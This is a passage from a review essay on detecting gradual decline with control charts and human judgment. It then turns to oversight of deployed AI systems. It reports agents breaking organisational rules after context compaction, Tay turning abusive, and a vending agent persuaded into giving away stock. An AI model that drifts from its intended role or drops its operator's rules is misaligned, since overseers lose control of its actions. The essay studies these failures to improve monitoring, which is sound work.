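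It's harder to say whether they saw the trends better, because real case counts come with no right answer and Stein and colleagues deliberately avoid calling any response correct. The extra "up" and "down" answers could be hits or false alarms, and there is reason to expect some of each. Neighbouring points in a seven-day average share six of their seven readings, so even independent noise becomes a line whose neighbouring points have a correlation of about 0.86. Correlated noise misled the trainee flood engineers, so smoothing may cause false alarms in data that weren't misleading before, although no one has tested this with stable records.

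A backward average also lags the trend. When the trend is steady, the seven-day line is three days late, and a seven-week average in the 500-case system would run 0.15 points below the true rate. That small error is worth accepting because the same averaging cuts the noise from 0.63 points to 0.24.

Smoothing probably helps most when people have little time to look. In *At a Glance*, Ryan, Mosca and colleagues (2018) measured how irregular a line chart is by how rarely stretches of the line repeat. People got worse at detecting changes as charts became more irregular, and beyond a certain point they did no better than chance. The link between irregularity and accuracy was stronger when people had a fifth of a second or less to look. Smoothing makes a line less irregular, so it should raise accuracy for someone who only glances at a wall of charts.

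### People and change-point algorithms

Statistical programs can also search a finished record for the moment when its level shifted. *Can You See The Change?* (Fudolig, Robinson and Vanderplas, 2025) compared such methods with people. Participants looked at a panel of scatterplots, one of which contained a vertical shift, and picked the one that seemed most different from the rest. A 2023 Iowa State University notice for a talk of the same title gives the number of participants as 210. Unlike simply asking people whether they see a change, this design doesn't reward those who see shifts everywhere.

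People, like the algorithms, found large shifts more often than small ones, and noise also affected whether they found them. When the shift was small compared with the noise, its direction and its position in the record mattered too. People's confidence rose with their accuracy when the shift stood out clearly from the noise. These results agree with the flood experiment, in which people came fairly close to a statistical model.

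As in the other graph experiments, though, the participants knew what to look for. An algorithm's main advantage over a person in an office is that it checks the record every week without a reminder. These studies also used sudden shifts, so they don't show how people compare with algorithms on drift.

### Yes-or-no charts

Another approach is to make gradual change look less gradual. In *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues showed people data on 80 years of winters in a fictional town. Half saw the average temperature for each year, and half saw only whether the lake had frozen. The researchers gave both kinds of graph the same correlation with time. Among the 766 people they analysed, those who saw the lake data rated the town as more affected by climate change (7.5 on a scale from 1 to 10) than those who saw the temperatures (6.6).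 The lake graphs also made people think the temperature had changed more, although they hadn't seen any temperature data.

Adding a trend line to the temperature graphs did not eliminate the difference in ratings. In a version with five real lakes, the binary graphs were rated 7.8 and the temperature graphs 6.7. The journal version, *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), presents the result as a way to improve climate communication while staying accurate.

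Liu and colleagues propose that an illusion of sudden change explains this. They asked another 392 people whether any point in the record departed markedly from the typical pattern. The underlying change was steady in every graph, yet 73% of those who saw the yes-or-no lake record and 56% of those who saw temperatures said yes. People who saw such a point rated the impact of climate change higher. A statistical model that looked for a single change point also tended to pick out particular years more sharply in the yes-or-no data. With temperatures, the model can treat a slow shift as ordinary variation. A yes-or-no record has no separate variation to absorb the shift, and a long run of "froze" followed by a long run of "did not freeze" looks like a sudden change.

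The effect may also arise because a lake that no longer freezes means no skating, which is easier to care about than a number. In a further experiment with 200 people, the researchers replaced "froze" with "below 29 °F". The emotional wording partly explained the effect when the trend was unclear, but not when it was clear.

Converting readings to yes or no discards information. For small changes in normal noise, splitting the readings at the old typical value keeps only about 64% of the evidence, so the expected t value for the 500-case system after 20 weeks would fall from 2.1 to about 1.6. If people react more strongly to a chart that contains less evidence, the display has probably changed their criterion and not their sensitivity. Every graph in these experiments contained a real trend, so the researchers could not measure how often a yes-or-no chart makes a stable process look as if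 it is getting worse. An overseer who sees a sudden shift in a gradual record may also waste time looking for a cause in that week. Still, if people see the decline and don't care, they need a lower criterion.

### Choosing the baseline and keeping it

If people's sense of normal moves with the data, a chart should work only if its baseline stays fixed. Someone has to choose that baseline, usually from a limited stretch of readings. An average of ten weeks from the claims office has a standard error of 0.2 percentage points. If the estimate is 0.2 points too high, the drifting rate takes four weeks to reach it, and the noise-free CUSUM crosses its limit in week 21, four weeks late. If the estimate is 0.2 points too low, the stable office always looks slightly worse than normal, and false alarms for a high rate occur about every 90 weeks, compared with about every 930 with the right baseline.

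Software defaults can do more damage than a bad estimate. If the user doesn't enter a target, the charting program described in SigmaXL's *Tabular CUSUM* uses the average of the data. A manager who loaded all 40 weeks of the decline would get a baseline of about 3%. With noise left out, the chart would raise its first alarm in week 6, because the error rate looked suspiciously *low*, and would not flag a high one until week 38.

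Updating the baseline as new data come in is worse still. If the baseline closes a fifth of the gap to the readings each week, as in the earlier model, the drift never gets more than 0.4 standard deviations ahead of it. The CUSUM subtracts 0.5 from that gap every week, so without noise its total stays at zero however bad the error rate becomes. A baseline sometimes does need updating, for example when a new type of claim is harder to process. The chart looks the same in either case, so the decision falls to a person whose own idea of normal may have been shifting all along.

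### Noise that carries over

If people read noisy trends about as well as the data allow, no chart can make up for a lack of evidence. This is clearest when readings are serially dependent. Suppose half of each week's noise carries over into the next. Charting software often estimates the standard deviation from the differences between neighbouring readings, as SigmaXL does by default. Serial dependence makes those differences smaller, so the estimate is only about 71% of the true value. The control limits on a Shewhart chart are then too close together, and about 3.4% of weeks in a stable office fall outside them. That is a false alarm about every 29 weeks, compared with every 370 weeks if the readings were independent.

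Correlated noise causes extra false alarms in the CUSUM even with the right standard deviation, because the CUSUM adds up runs of high readings. By a rough calculation, false alarms for a high rate would come about once a year instead of once in 18 years. Restoring the original false-alarm rate would mean raising the limit from 5 to 12 or 13, which the noise-free total reaches in week 24. People make the same error, but a chart has the advantage that someone can correct it once, by measuring the correlation and setting the limit accordingly. As with the ozone record, that measurement takes a long time.

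### What an alarm means, and what happens next

Charts don't remove system neglect either. A chart allows for the noise, but the chance that an alarm is real still depends on how often the process goes wrong. Suppose a CUSUM gives a false alarm for a high rate once in 930 weeks and catches every real drift. If real drifts begin once in five years, nearly four out of five alarms are genuine. If they begin once in fifty years, only about one in four is. A manager with 50 independent CUSUM charts would get a false alarm, for a high or low rate, about every nine weeks, which is often enough for the manager to learn to ignore alarms.

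A chart covers only what somebody measures, so it is tempting to add more charts. If the office's letters become harder to understand but contain no more errors, the CUSUM stays at zero. A company can miss a decline in an AI system in the same way if it doesn't track the quality that is getting worse. The attention view predicts this limit, because a slow change that isn't on any chart produces no signal to notice.

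Finally, an organisation may respond to an unwelcome alarm by loosening the chart. The obvious way to do this is to raise the limit, which is fairly harmless for detecting drift.

| Limit h | Noise-free alarm for the 500-case system | Average time between false alarms, in either direction |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Week 16 | 3 years |
| 5 | Week 17 | 9 years |
| 8 | Week 20 | About 180 years |

A higher limit greatly reduces false alarms and delays detection by only a few weeks, because the drift adds to the total faster and faster. An office that gets many false alarms may be right to raise the limit.

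Resetting the baseline after an alarm is much worse. Suppose managers respond to the alarm in week 17 by deciding that 2.85% is what the office can reasonably achieve now, and restart the chart from there. The next alarm comes 17 weeks later, at 3.7%. Each time, they see an increase of less than one percentage point, which is easier to explain away than the full rise from 2%. NASA's experience base grew in this way with each damaged ring, and the normalization of deviance predicts that a control chart's baseline would also drift unless someone outside the office controls it. No study has tracked how often organisations reset their charts like this, although the settings are usually on file, so it would be easy to check.

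A better way to restart a CUSUM chart after a repair is to keep the old baseline and start the total at half the limit instead of zero, as Lucas and Crosier suggested in 1982. If the repair has failed, the next alarm comes sooner. For a shift of one standard deviation, *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives an average of 6.4 readings instead of 10.4. The time between false alarms drops only from 465 readings to 430.

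## Do people notice when an automated or AI aid gets worse?

A control chart can track an automated aid's accuracy if somebody checks a sample of its answers. Often nobody does, so only the people who use the aid could notice a decline. They see one suggestion at a time and may never learn whether it was right. Researchers who study how people work with machines use the term *silent degradation* for a drop in an automated system's reliability that happens without any warning from the system.

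Obvious failures are easier to notice. In the driving study *How Can I Trust You?*, trust fell after the automation first failed, then began to rise again within ten seconds of the end of the second failure. When an aid gets worse without such failures, only its error rate changes.

### Scratches on phone screens

*Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most precise measurements, from a reanalysis of an inspection experiment. Sixty people looked for scratches on smartphone screens with the help of an automated aid, in 12 scenarios each. A training phase of 60 to 100 screens showed them how reliable the aid was, either 75% or 90%. Over the next 100 screens, its reliability either stayed the same or was 5 or 10 percentage points lower. Participants checked each of the aid's answers and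 pressed a "Failure" button as soon as they judged that its reliability had dropped permanently.

Tan and colleagues fitted curves of this form to the button presses:

chance of having reported a loss = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × loss))

Here a determines how often people report a loss when there is none, and b determines how steeply reports increase with the size of the loss. The chance of a report reaches 50% when the loss equals −a/b, which Tan and colleagues call the detection threshold. By the 100th screen, the threshold was 2.5 points for aids that started at 75% (a = −0.788, b = 0.312) and 4.6 points for aids that started at 90% (a = −2.359, b = 0.514).

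People reach a 50% chance of reporting a loss at a smaller loss with a mediocre aid than with a good one, but this may be because they report more losses that haven't happened. On the same curves, the chance of a report when the loss is zero is 31% for the mediocre aid and 9% for the good one. People who often make such false reports will reach 50% at a small loss, whether or not they can see it.

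The table compares the curves with a calculated benchmark, an observer who knows the aid's old error rate and knows that the scenarios are split equally among no loss, a 5-point loss and a 10-point loss. After 100 screens, this observer reports a loss if one is more likely than not, which takes at least 27 errors from an aid that used to make 25 per 100, or at least 13 from an aid that used to make 10.

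| Starting reliability | Loss | Typical participant reports a loss | Benchmark observer reports a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | None | 31% | 36% |
| 75% | 5 points | 68% | 78% |
| 75% | 10 points | 91% | 96% |
| 90% | None | 9% | 20% |
| 90% | 5 points | 55% | 75% |
| 90% | 10 points | 94% | 97% |

The typical participant came close to the benchmark when the aid started at 75%. When it started at 90%, the typical participant made fewer false reports than the benchmark but missed nearly half of the 5-point losses, while the benchmark missed a quarter. The main difference is therefore in the criterion, or how much evidence is needed before reporting a loss.

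By contrast, the curves imply greater sensitivity to losses in aids that started out more reliable. For a 5-point loss, d′ is about 1.0 for aids that started at 75% and 1.5 for aids that started at 90%. A d′ of 1 takes a loss of about 5.2 points from 75% and 3.5 points from 90%, so the order of the two thresholds reverses. This makes sense, because five extra errors per 100 stand out more against the usual 10 than against the usual 25. It also fits the original analysis of the experiment, in which people who started with the more reliable aid reported losses later but more accurately.

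The benchmark assumes that errors fell at random and that the loss began with the first monitored screen. With the 90% aid and a 10-point loss, the fitted curves give people a d′ of 2.9, slightly above the benchmark's 2.8, which people could not achieve under those assumptions. Either the curves overstate people's performance or the experiment spread errors more evenly than chance would. It is safer to conclude that people used much of the available evidence than that they used nearly all of it. A less encouraging virtual-reality study, *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes* (2024), found that the way people observe changes in a robot's reliability differs from what the probabilities predict.

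Tan and colleagues suggest that a reliable start gives people a strong expectation, so they dismiss early errors as chance. System neglect could also explain the difference in false reports, because an aid that makes 25 errors in 100 screens will produce more clusters of errors by chance than one that makes 10. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because the more reliable aid was also the less noisy one.

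Participants also varied a great deal in how readily they made a report. With the 75% aid and no loss, the model's estimated chance of a false report is about 75% for someone one standard deviation more inclined to report than the typical participant, and about 6% for someone one standard deviation less inclined. If a company relies on one person to report that its aid has got worse, whether it gets a report may depend more on who that person is than on the aid.

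### Thresholds that fall as time passes

Tan and colleagues also calculated thresholds for earlier in the task. After 20 screens, the thresholds were 18.2 points for the 75% aid and 15.7 for the 90% aid. Both are extrapolated well beyond the data, because no scenario had a loss above 10 points. The fitted chances within the tested range are safer to use. After 20 screens, a typical participant had about a 14% chance of having reported a 10-point loss with either aid.

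The thresholds fell steadily with time, partly because people get better at noticing a loss as evidence builds up. They also fell because each scenario counts as reported from the first button press onward, so the share of scenarios with a report can only rise. Even for the 75% aid with no loss, the fitted chance of a report rises from 2% after 20 screens to 31% after 100. If that curve continued, it would pass 50% after about 150 screens. The threshold would then be zero, and a typical participant would probably have reported a decline in an aid that had not changed.

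More screens help an observer who doesn't press the button too readily. Someone who knew the old error rate would need about 144 screens with the 90% aid, or 300 with the 75% aid, to detect a 5-point loss with a d′ of 2. A hundred screens were therefore too few for anyone to detect the smaller loss reliably.

The reanalysis gives the size of each loss but not whether it was sudden or gradual, so it can't show whether people miss slow declines. Participants also had an advantage over most users because they knew the aid might get worse and had a button to press if it did.

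### Judging an aid without knowing the right answers

The phone-screen inspectors could check the aid's answers by looking, but many users can't and must judge its quality some other way. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) cites work by Lu and Yin showing that people who get little feedback on performance fall back on rules of thumb, which can lead them to rely on an aid too much or too little.

One obvious rule is to trust an aid that agrees with you. Suppose that a task has two possible answers, that a person alone is right with probability a, and that the aid is right with probability r, independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

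chance of agreement = a × r + (1 − a)(1 − r)

If the person is right 60% of the time, a perfect aid agrees with them 60% of the time and an aid that guesses agrees 50% of the time. A 10-point fall in the aid's reliability therefore lowers agreement by only 2 points. Over 50 cases, chance alone moves the rate of agreement by about 7 points in either direction, so the fall is almost impossible to notice. Someone who is only guessing agrees with the aid 50% of the time however reliable it is, so they can't use agreement to judge its reliability.

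A research group at Dalhousie University in Canada ran three versions of an experiment in which participants decided whether an image of coloured squares contained more blue or more orange. The task was hard because the split was 51 to 49, and an automated aid recommended an answer. Over six blocks of 50 images, the aid's reliability fell from 100% to 50% for one group and rose from 50% to 100% for the other, changing by 10 points from each block to the next. Every ten images, participants moved a slider to show how far they agreed that they could trust the aid.

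| Version | People | Right answers shown? | Trust when the aid got worse | Trust when the aid got better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 98 | No | Rose at first, then fell | Fell |
| Second | 80 | No | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Third | 80 | Yes | No detectable change | No detectable change, but lower throughout |

In the first version, trust fell even among people whose aid went from guessing to perfect. Frequent disagreement may be one reason, since the agreement rule implies that a person who is right 60% of the time would have disagreed with that aid in half of the cases at the start and still in 40% at the end. The researchers suggest instead that the bad start damaged trust and later improvement could not repair it. They then ran another 49 people whose aid started at 70%, and those people's trust rose over the first four blocks before levelling off. This supports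 the researchers' explanation, but they recruited the two samples at different times, and the 70% group reported lower trust than the 50% group in the first block, even though its aid was better.

The decline in trust among people whose aid got worse is not clear evidence that they noticed, because trust also fell in the other group and some of the decline may have had nothing to do with the aid. In the second version, *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024) asked people for an answer both before and after the aid's recommendation, to measure how often they switched to the aid's answer when it differed from their own. Trust stayed flat in both groups, but switching fell by about 3 percentage points per block as the aid got worse and rose by about 2 points per block as it got better. Neither trend was significant by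 itself, though the difference between them was clear.

People can follow a bad aid less often without noticing that it is bad. When a good aid disagrees with someone, that person is usually wrong and may already feel unsure, so they readily switch to its answer. As the aid gets worse, the person is more often right and more often sure when it disagrees, so they would switch less often even if they never formed an opinion about the aid's record. Holland and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it would account for a change in behaviour without a change in trust.

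### What feedback adds

People who learn the right answer after each case have much better evidence of how accurate an aid is. The third version of the Dalhousie experiment, reported in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (Holland and Neyedli, 2025), gave participants this feedback. Participants whose aid began at 100% accuracy trusted it more throughout than those whose aid began at 50%. Neither group's trust changed detectably over the six blocks, although Holland and Neyedli had expected it to follow the aid's accuracy.

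In the last block, an aid that had once made no errors was wrong in about 25 of 50 cases. Participants were shown the right answer every time, which gave them strong evidence that the aid had got worse. But their own accuracy fell along with the aid's, so many of them must have kept following it. Holland and Neyedli suggest that people became complacent and stopped examining the aid because they had decided early that it worked well.

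However, a rating of a statement such as "I can trust the automated system" does not directly measure whether people noticed the system getting worse, and online workers may leave a slider in much the same place each time it appears. The statistical test comparing the two groups has 452 degrees of freedom for 80 people, so it seems to have counted each person's six blocks as separate observations, which makes the difference between the groups less certain than it looks.

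Feedback made a large difference with AI chatbots. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with a large language model assistant. In the first four conversations, the researchers had the assistant argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The fifth conversation tested how much people still relied on it.

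When people got feedback after each conversation, the assistant that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, compared with 21% for the one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so a perfect record gave the assistant no advantage. The agreement rule would have been little use here, because students in a pretest answered the average question correctly 47% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

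These assistants' records did not change during the first four conversations, so the experiments tested whether people can tell a good assistant from a bad one, which is easier than noticing that a good one has become worse. The difference between the good and bad assistants was also extreme. An assistant that falls from 95% to 90% would give its users one extra error in 20 conversations, which is little evidence of a decline even with feedback.

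### How people update their estimates

Feedback also had a clear effect in experiments at the University of Western Australia, where 240 students classified ships with help from an automated aid. After every ship they learned the correct answer and then estimated the chance that the aid's next classification would be right. The aid's reliability changed abruptly and without warning. In one condition it alternated between 95% and 55% every 40 ships. In others it started at 90%, dropped to 70%, 50% or 30% for 40 ships and then recovered.

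On average, people's estimates of the aid's reliability moved towards the true value, but they lagged behind it and never fully caught up. The latest result had a large effect, so a single error lowered the estimate sharply.

In 2024, researchers compared seven models of how the students might have learned. The simplest successful model works like the moving baseline. After each case, it moves its estimate of the aid's reliability a fraction α of the way towards 1 if the aid was right and towards 0 if it was wrong. The best model overall keeps two such estimates, one that changes slowly and one that changes quickly. It uses the slow one until the two differ by more than a set amount, then switches to the fast one. It did best in seven of the eight conditions, partly because it can respond strongly to a recent error without discarding the longer record.

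Averages hide large differences between students, though. Among students whose data clearly favoured one model, between 7% and 47%, depending on the condition, were best fitted by a model in which the estimate never changed. This was especially common when the aid's accuracy dropped only from 90% to 70%, which meant 12 errors in 40 ships instead of 4. Many of these students could see the evidence and were asked directly about it after every ship, but still showed no response that the learning models could detect. Another 9% to 37% were best fitted by a model in which the estimate stayed fixed until the evidence against it grew too strong, then changed all at once.

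The Dalhousie participants also saw the right answers, yet their trust did not change. The difference may come from the specific question, because asking for the chance that the next answer will be right directs attention to the aid's record, much as the voice experiments directed listeners to the pitch. But the experiments also differed in the task, the participants and the size of the jumps, so this is only an inference until someone varies the question alone.

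### Following an aid after it fails

Noticing a decline is useful only if people then act on it. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) reanalysed a chess experiment in which 100 people solved 30 problems. They chose a move, saw an AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. For one group, the quality of the suggestions dropped from 80% to 20% after the 20th problem.

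Before the drop, this group's final choice was a good move 69.6% of the time. That fell to 20.8% in the next five problems and was 32.8% in the last five. The quality of their first choices, made before they saw the AI's suggestion, did not detectably change, so the decline came from the advice, not from harder problems. Someone who accepted every suggestion after the drop would have chosen a good move about 20% of the time, which suggests that people at first kept following nearly all of the AI's suggestions.

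The partial recovery shows that some people adjusted within ten problems, though only 4 of the 48 people in the main analysis returned to 90% of their earlier performance. People who could tell which suggestions were bad had reason to adjust faster, because an aid that is right 80% of the time gives four or more bad suggestions out of five less than 1% of the time.

People who distrust an aid in general also avoid its errors, so doing well after a failure doesn't prove that they detected it. Liu's reanalysis of an art-judgment study with 244 participants shows this. When the AI's advice was wrong, seeing it reduced people's accuracy from 51% to 34%. Those who were least affected by the wrong advice tended to do worse on the 19 judgments where the advice was right. In signal detection terms, many of them had a stricter criterion for accepting advice rather than a better ability to recognize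 bad advice. A similar dermatology study, whose 223 participants averaged 15.5 years of experience, found a smaller fall, from 51% to 44%.

In another study that Liu reanalysed, a tutorial helped people judge their own performance on logic problems more accurately, but they handled wrong advice no better afterwards.

### What a good start does

People reasonably expect an aid that works well at first to keep working well. This becomes a problem if they still expect it after the aid gets worse, as the students in the cholesterol experiment did. The phone-screen inspectors demanded more evidence from the aid that had started at 90%, and Holland and Neyedli's participants kept trusting an aid that had started at 100%.

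Jones and colleagues' first experiment offers a small test of what happens when an assistant's perfect record ends. For 24 students, the assistant argued for the right answer in four conversations and then for a false claim in the fifth. Their confidence shifted towards the assistant's side by about 46 points on average, almost the same as the 45 points for all students with a helpful assistant. However, four correct answers are a short record, and the students were easy to sway on the final questions because those were the ones each had felt least sure about.

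Jones and colleagues found that people tended to rely heavily on conversational assistants from the first conversations, and relied on them less only after seeing evidence of errors. In their fourth experiment, people accepted advice from language models 83% of the time and from other people 65% of the time. A decline in these assistants may therefore go unnoticed for longer, because users start with almost full trust and only feedback lowers it.

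A good start did not increase trust in the second Dalhousie experiment, where people whose aid began at 100% trusted it no more than people whose aid began at 50%. That experiment didn't show participants the right answers, so they may not have known that their aid had started out perfect. If so, a good start increases trust only when people can see that it was good, as someone who checked an aid carefully before relying on it usually can.

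### The missing experiment on drift

None of these experiments clearly tested drift. The chess aid and the ship classifier changed in jumps of 15 to 60 points, the chatbots' records stayed fixed before the final conversation, and the timing of the loss in the phone-screen scenarios is unclear. The Dalhousie aid comes closest because it declined in five equal steps, but each step was 10 points. In the first two versions, each new block also took participants to a new imaginary soil site, and in the first version the researchers had told them that the aid's accuracy might vary from site to site. The aid declined about 2,000 times as fast per case as the 500-case system, which loses 0.05 points over 500 cases.

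Suppose that an aid declines more slowly, with its reliability falling steadily from 90% to 80% over 300 cases (0.033 points per case), and that a user learns the right answer each time and updates with α at 0.05. The learning model's rule for the gap suggests that the user's estimate would settle less than one point above the true reliability, apart from fluctuations caused by individual errors. The user could say roughly how reliable the aid was at any point in the decline. But the model doesn't store the original 90%, so the same user might not be able to say that the aid had got worse.

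An experiment could test this by asking people how reliable the aid is now and whether it has declined since the start, with stable aids and matched sudden drops for comparison. People would see enough evidence to detect the gradual fall, since an observer who knew the old rate would have a d′ of about 3.3. If people judged the aid's current reliability well but the change badly, showing them its early record would probably help more than telling them to pay closer attention.

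## Would overseers of working AI systems notice a slow decline?

In laboratory studies, people judged an aid over a few hundred cases at most. Companies run AI systems for months, and nobody has followed the overseers of a working system through a slow decline from start to finish. The AI system can get worse, and so can the oversight, as people pay less attention and rules loosen. Tests and company records measure decline in the AI system, but evidence about decline in the oversight comes mostly from published documents and from people's descriptions of their own habits.

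AI researchers often use "drift" for any change in a system's behaviour, even a sudden one. Here it still means only a gradual change, because some of the best-documented declines were step changes.

### Accuracy that falls while other scores hold up

A company can rarely check every answer its AI system gives, because someone would have to know the right answer. It can more easily check whether the answers are coherent, or whether the system answers the same way when asked twice. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, tested whether these checks give any warning when accuracy falls.

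Three language models each worked through 30 conversations of 100 turns. In each turn, a user reported an event, such as a delivery of 40 crates to a warehouse, and asked a question with one correct answer, such as how many crates the warehouse now held. A separate program computed the answers. Şenol set the difficulty for each model in advance and kept it constant in some conversations, so that harder questions could not explain a decline there.

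In all three models, accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20. Even when the questions stayed easy, the models got only 10% to 14% right after turn 20. They got 82% to 86% right when Şenol replaced the transcript with a short, correct summary of the current state. The table shows the scores for GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI.

| Score | What it measures | Turns 1–5 | Turns 81–100 |
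|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The answer is correct | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Consistency | Repeated replies give the same answer | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Coherence | Neighbouring steps of reasoning don't contradict each other | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Stability | Repeated replies are worded alike | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Consistency fell only after most of the accuracy was lost, and between turns 6 and 15 consistency rose while accuracy halved. Şenol's explanation is that a model can reason coherently and repeatably from a wrong starting point. If the transcript contains a wrong count of crates, the model can add the next delivery correctly and reach the same wrong total every time.

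A person reading these replies would probably also miss the decline, but the study had no human readers, so this is an inference. The tasks were all a kind of bookkeeping, and the models were not the strongest available. The study left out a stronger model, Gemma 4 31B, because it did too well even on the hardest questions. The study is a clear example of silent degradation, but most of the collapse happened within 20 turns, so it provides little evidence about declines that take months.

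### What one conversation can reveal

Şenol also fed the scores into statistical alarms, including the CUSUM. With the full transcript, the alarms failed because accuracy began to fall at the first turn, leaving no stable baseline. With the correct summaries, the early collapse disappeared and only the planned changes in difficulty remained. An improved CUSUM, which Şenol designed after seeing the first results, caught the change in 13 to 15 of the 18 conversations for each model using accuracy. It caught only 5 to 8 using coherence, which doesn't require the right answers to compute.

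Even with accurate scores, a single conversation contains little evidence. Suppose accuracy is p₀ before a change and p₁ after it, and someone checks n answers once, accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm. For an 80% chance of detecting the fall, it must be at least

p₀ − p₁ = (1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / √n

If accuracy starts at 80%, an overseer checking the last 20 answers from one conversation can detect only a fall of about 24 percentage points or more. Pooling 20 answers from each of six conversations lowers this threshold to 10 points, and pooling 18 conversations lowers it to 5. Checking after every turn makes false alarms more likely, and guarding against them means a fall must be larger to be detected.

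The company that runs a system can therefore notice a decline much more easily than any one user, if it knows the right answers for a sample of cases. By the same formula, a company whose system is right 90% of the time would need to check about 250 answers to detect a fall of five percentage points, and about 5,700 to detect a fall of one point.

### Rules that drop out of an agent's history

An AI agent is a system in which a language model carries out many steps on its own. In long tasks, the record of earlier steps outgrows what the model can take in, so the software replaces older parts with a summary in a process called compaction. The summary may leave out a rule the agent is supposed to follow.

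*Governance Decay* (2026) reports an experiment with seven models and 1,323 trials. No model broke the rules while they stayed in the agent's full history. After the history was compacted once, the models broke them in 30% of trials. Violations of an organisation's own rules rose most, from 0% to 50%, while violations of safety norms the models had already learned in training rose by only 6 percentage points.

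The evidence from other coding sessions is weaker. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), agents broke 7 of the 24 rules (29%) that a summary had dropped and that later became relevant, and 26 of the 137 rules (19%) that summaries had kept. With so few violations, the difference could be due to chance, and the researchers do not claim that dropped rules cause violations. Half of the dropped rules never became relevant again.

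When a summary drops a rule, the agent loses it all at once. An overseer might still experience this as a gradual decline, because the agent may not break the rule until long after the summary.

### What the incident databases contain

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 incidents from two public databases into 12 kinds of failure between people and AI agents. It classes 56 of them (8%) as accumulated behavioural drift, in which an agent's behaviour moves away from its intended role, or from what the user currently wants, over repeated interaction. A person was involved in every action the agent took in 43 of these incidents, and the agent worked largely on its own in the other 13.

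Microsoft's chatbot Tay turned abusive within 16 hours of its release in response to what users wrote to it. In one of the slower cases, an agent based on the AI model Claude ran an office vending business for three weeks. Customers kept persuading it to cut prices and give away stock, and the business went broke.

The figure of 56 is weak evidence of how common drift is, and Wang and colleagues warn that their counts describe only the public record. The databases leave out declines that nobody noticed and, like accident inquiries, agents that drifted without causing trouble. The search also missed relevant cases. When the researchers checked 280 of the 2,775 records they had set aside, they found 23 that belonged in the study, which implies about 230 among all the records set aside.

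### Two declines in Claude's answers

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes the best-documented field case. On 5 August 2025, a fault began sending about 0.8% of requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. Users started reporting worse answers in early August, but Anthropic found these reports hard to tell from normal variation in user feedback.

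Updates on 25 and 26 August introduced two more faults, one of which occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread its traffic sent many more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, this affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. By late August, about three weeks after the first fault, the reports were frequent and persistent enough that Anthropic opened an investigation. Engineers released the first fix on 2 September. On 12 September, Anthropic announced in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found the root causes.

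The small share of affected requests explains much of the delay. If 10% of answers are normally bad and 30% of answers to misrouted requests are, then misrouting 0.8% of requests raises the overall rate of bad answers only to 10.16%. By the formula above, detecting that rise would take about 220,000 checked answers. If 16% of requests are misrouted, the rate reaches 13.2%, and about 600 checked answers would be enough. The 10% and 30% are invented for illustration, but similar figures would give much the same contrast.

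Once a request had gone to the wrong server, the same user's follow-up requests tended to go there too, so some people got a run of bad answers while others saw nothing wrong. Anthropic's own tests missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read.

Anthropic confirmed the decline by tracing user reports to three faults. For one fault, engineers wrote a small program that reproduced the error on the affected type of chip but gave correct results on ordinary processors. Specific reports helped them isolate the causes.

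In this case, users noticed the problem before Anthropic's tests detected it. But nobody has published how often complaints rise when nothing has changed, so it is impossible to tell whether Anthropic's criterion for investigating was too strict. The faults were step changes that affected a small and then a growing share of traffic, and their combined effect resembled drift.

Something similar happened with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in March and April 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that affected different users on different schedules. Anthropic again found early reports hard to tell from normal variation, and at first neither staff who used the product nor its tests reproduced the problems. One fault made the agent discard its earlier reasoning at every turn, but only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour.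 Another change told the model to write shorter replies. Weeks of testing had shown no harm from this change, but when Anthropic later ran a broader set of tests, one showed a 3% drop.

The third change caused a decline that the company saw and accepted. Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning because its tests showed that less reasoning gave slightly worse results in much less time, and it told users about the change. It reversed the decision a month later, after users objected.

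### Retesting on fixed tasks

A slow decline is easier to check for in an AI system than in most of the processes where people have missed one. Fisheries scientists cannot go back and count the fish of 1950, but a company can keep an old version of its model and give the old and new versions the same questions. It can also have the same AI model grade both sets of answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that the grader's biases cancel out as long as they stay the same before and after the change. Human reviewers' standards may shift, so their biases may not cancel out.

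Customers may need to retest too, because a provider can change a hosted model without changing the address that their software calls (*Test Before You Deploy*, 2026). The paper proposes that customers write down rules for acceptable behaviour, such as requiring login code to pass security tests, and check the model against them.

Retesting can be very cheap. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sends a model the single letter "x" and records the probabilities it assigns to the most likely next pieces of text. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, so the researchers average several requests and test whether the averages from two dates differ by more than noise would explain. In trials on small models, the method could often detect a single step of further training. Hourly checks cost about $0.14 a year, compared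 with $332 for a short knowledge test at the same frequency.

Chauvin and colleagues used the method to check 189 live services every hour for over four months. They found 36 likely changes across six of the ten providers in about 31 years of combined tracking, or slightly more than one per service per year. However, most services don't provide the probabilities the method needs, and the method can't tell whether a model has got better or worse.

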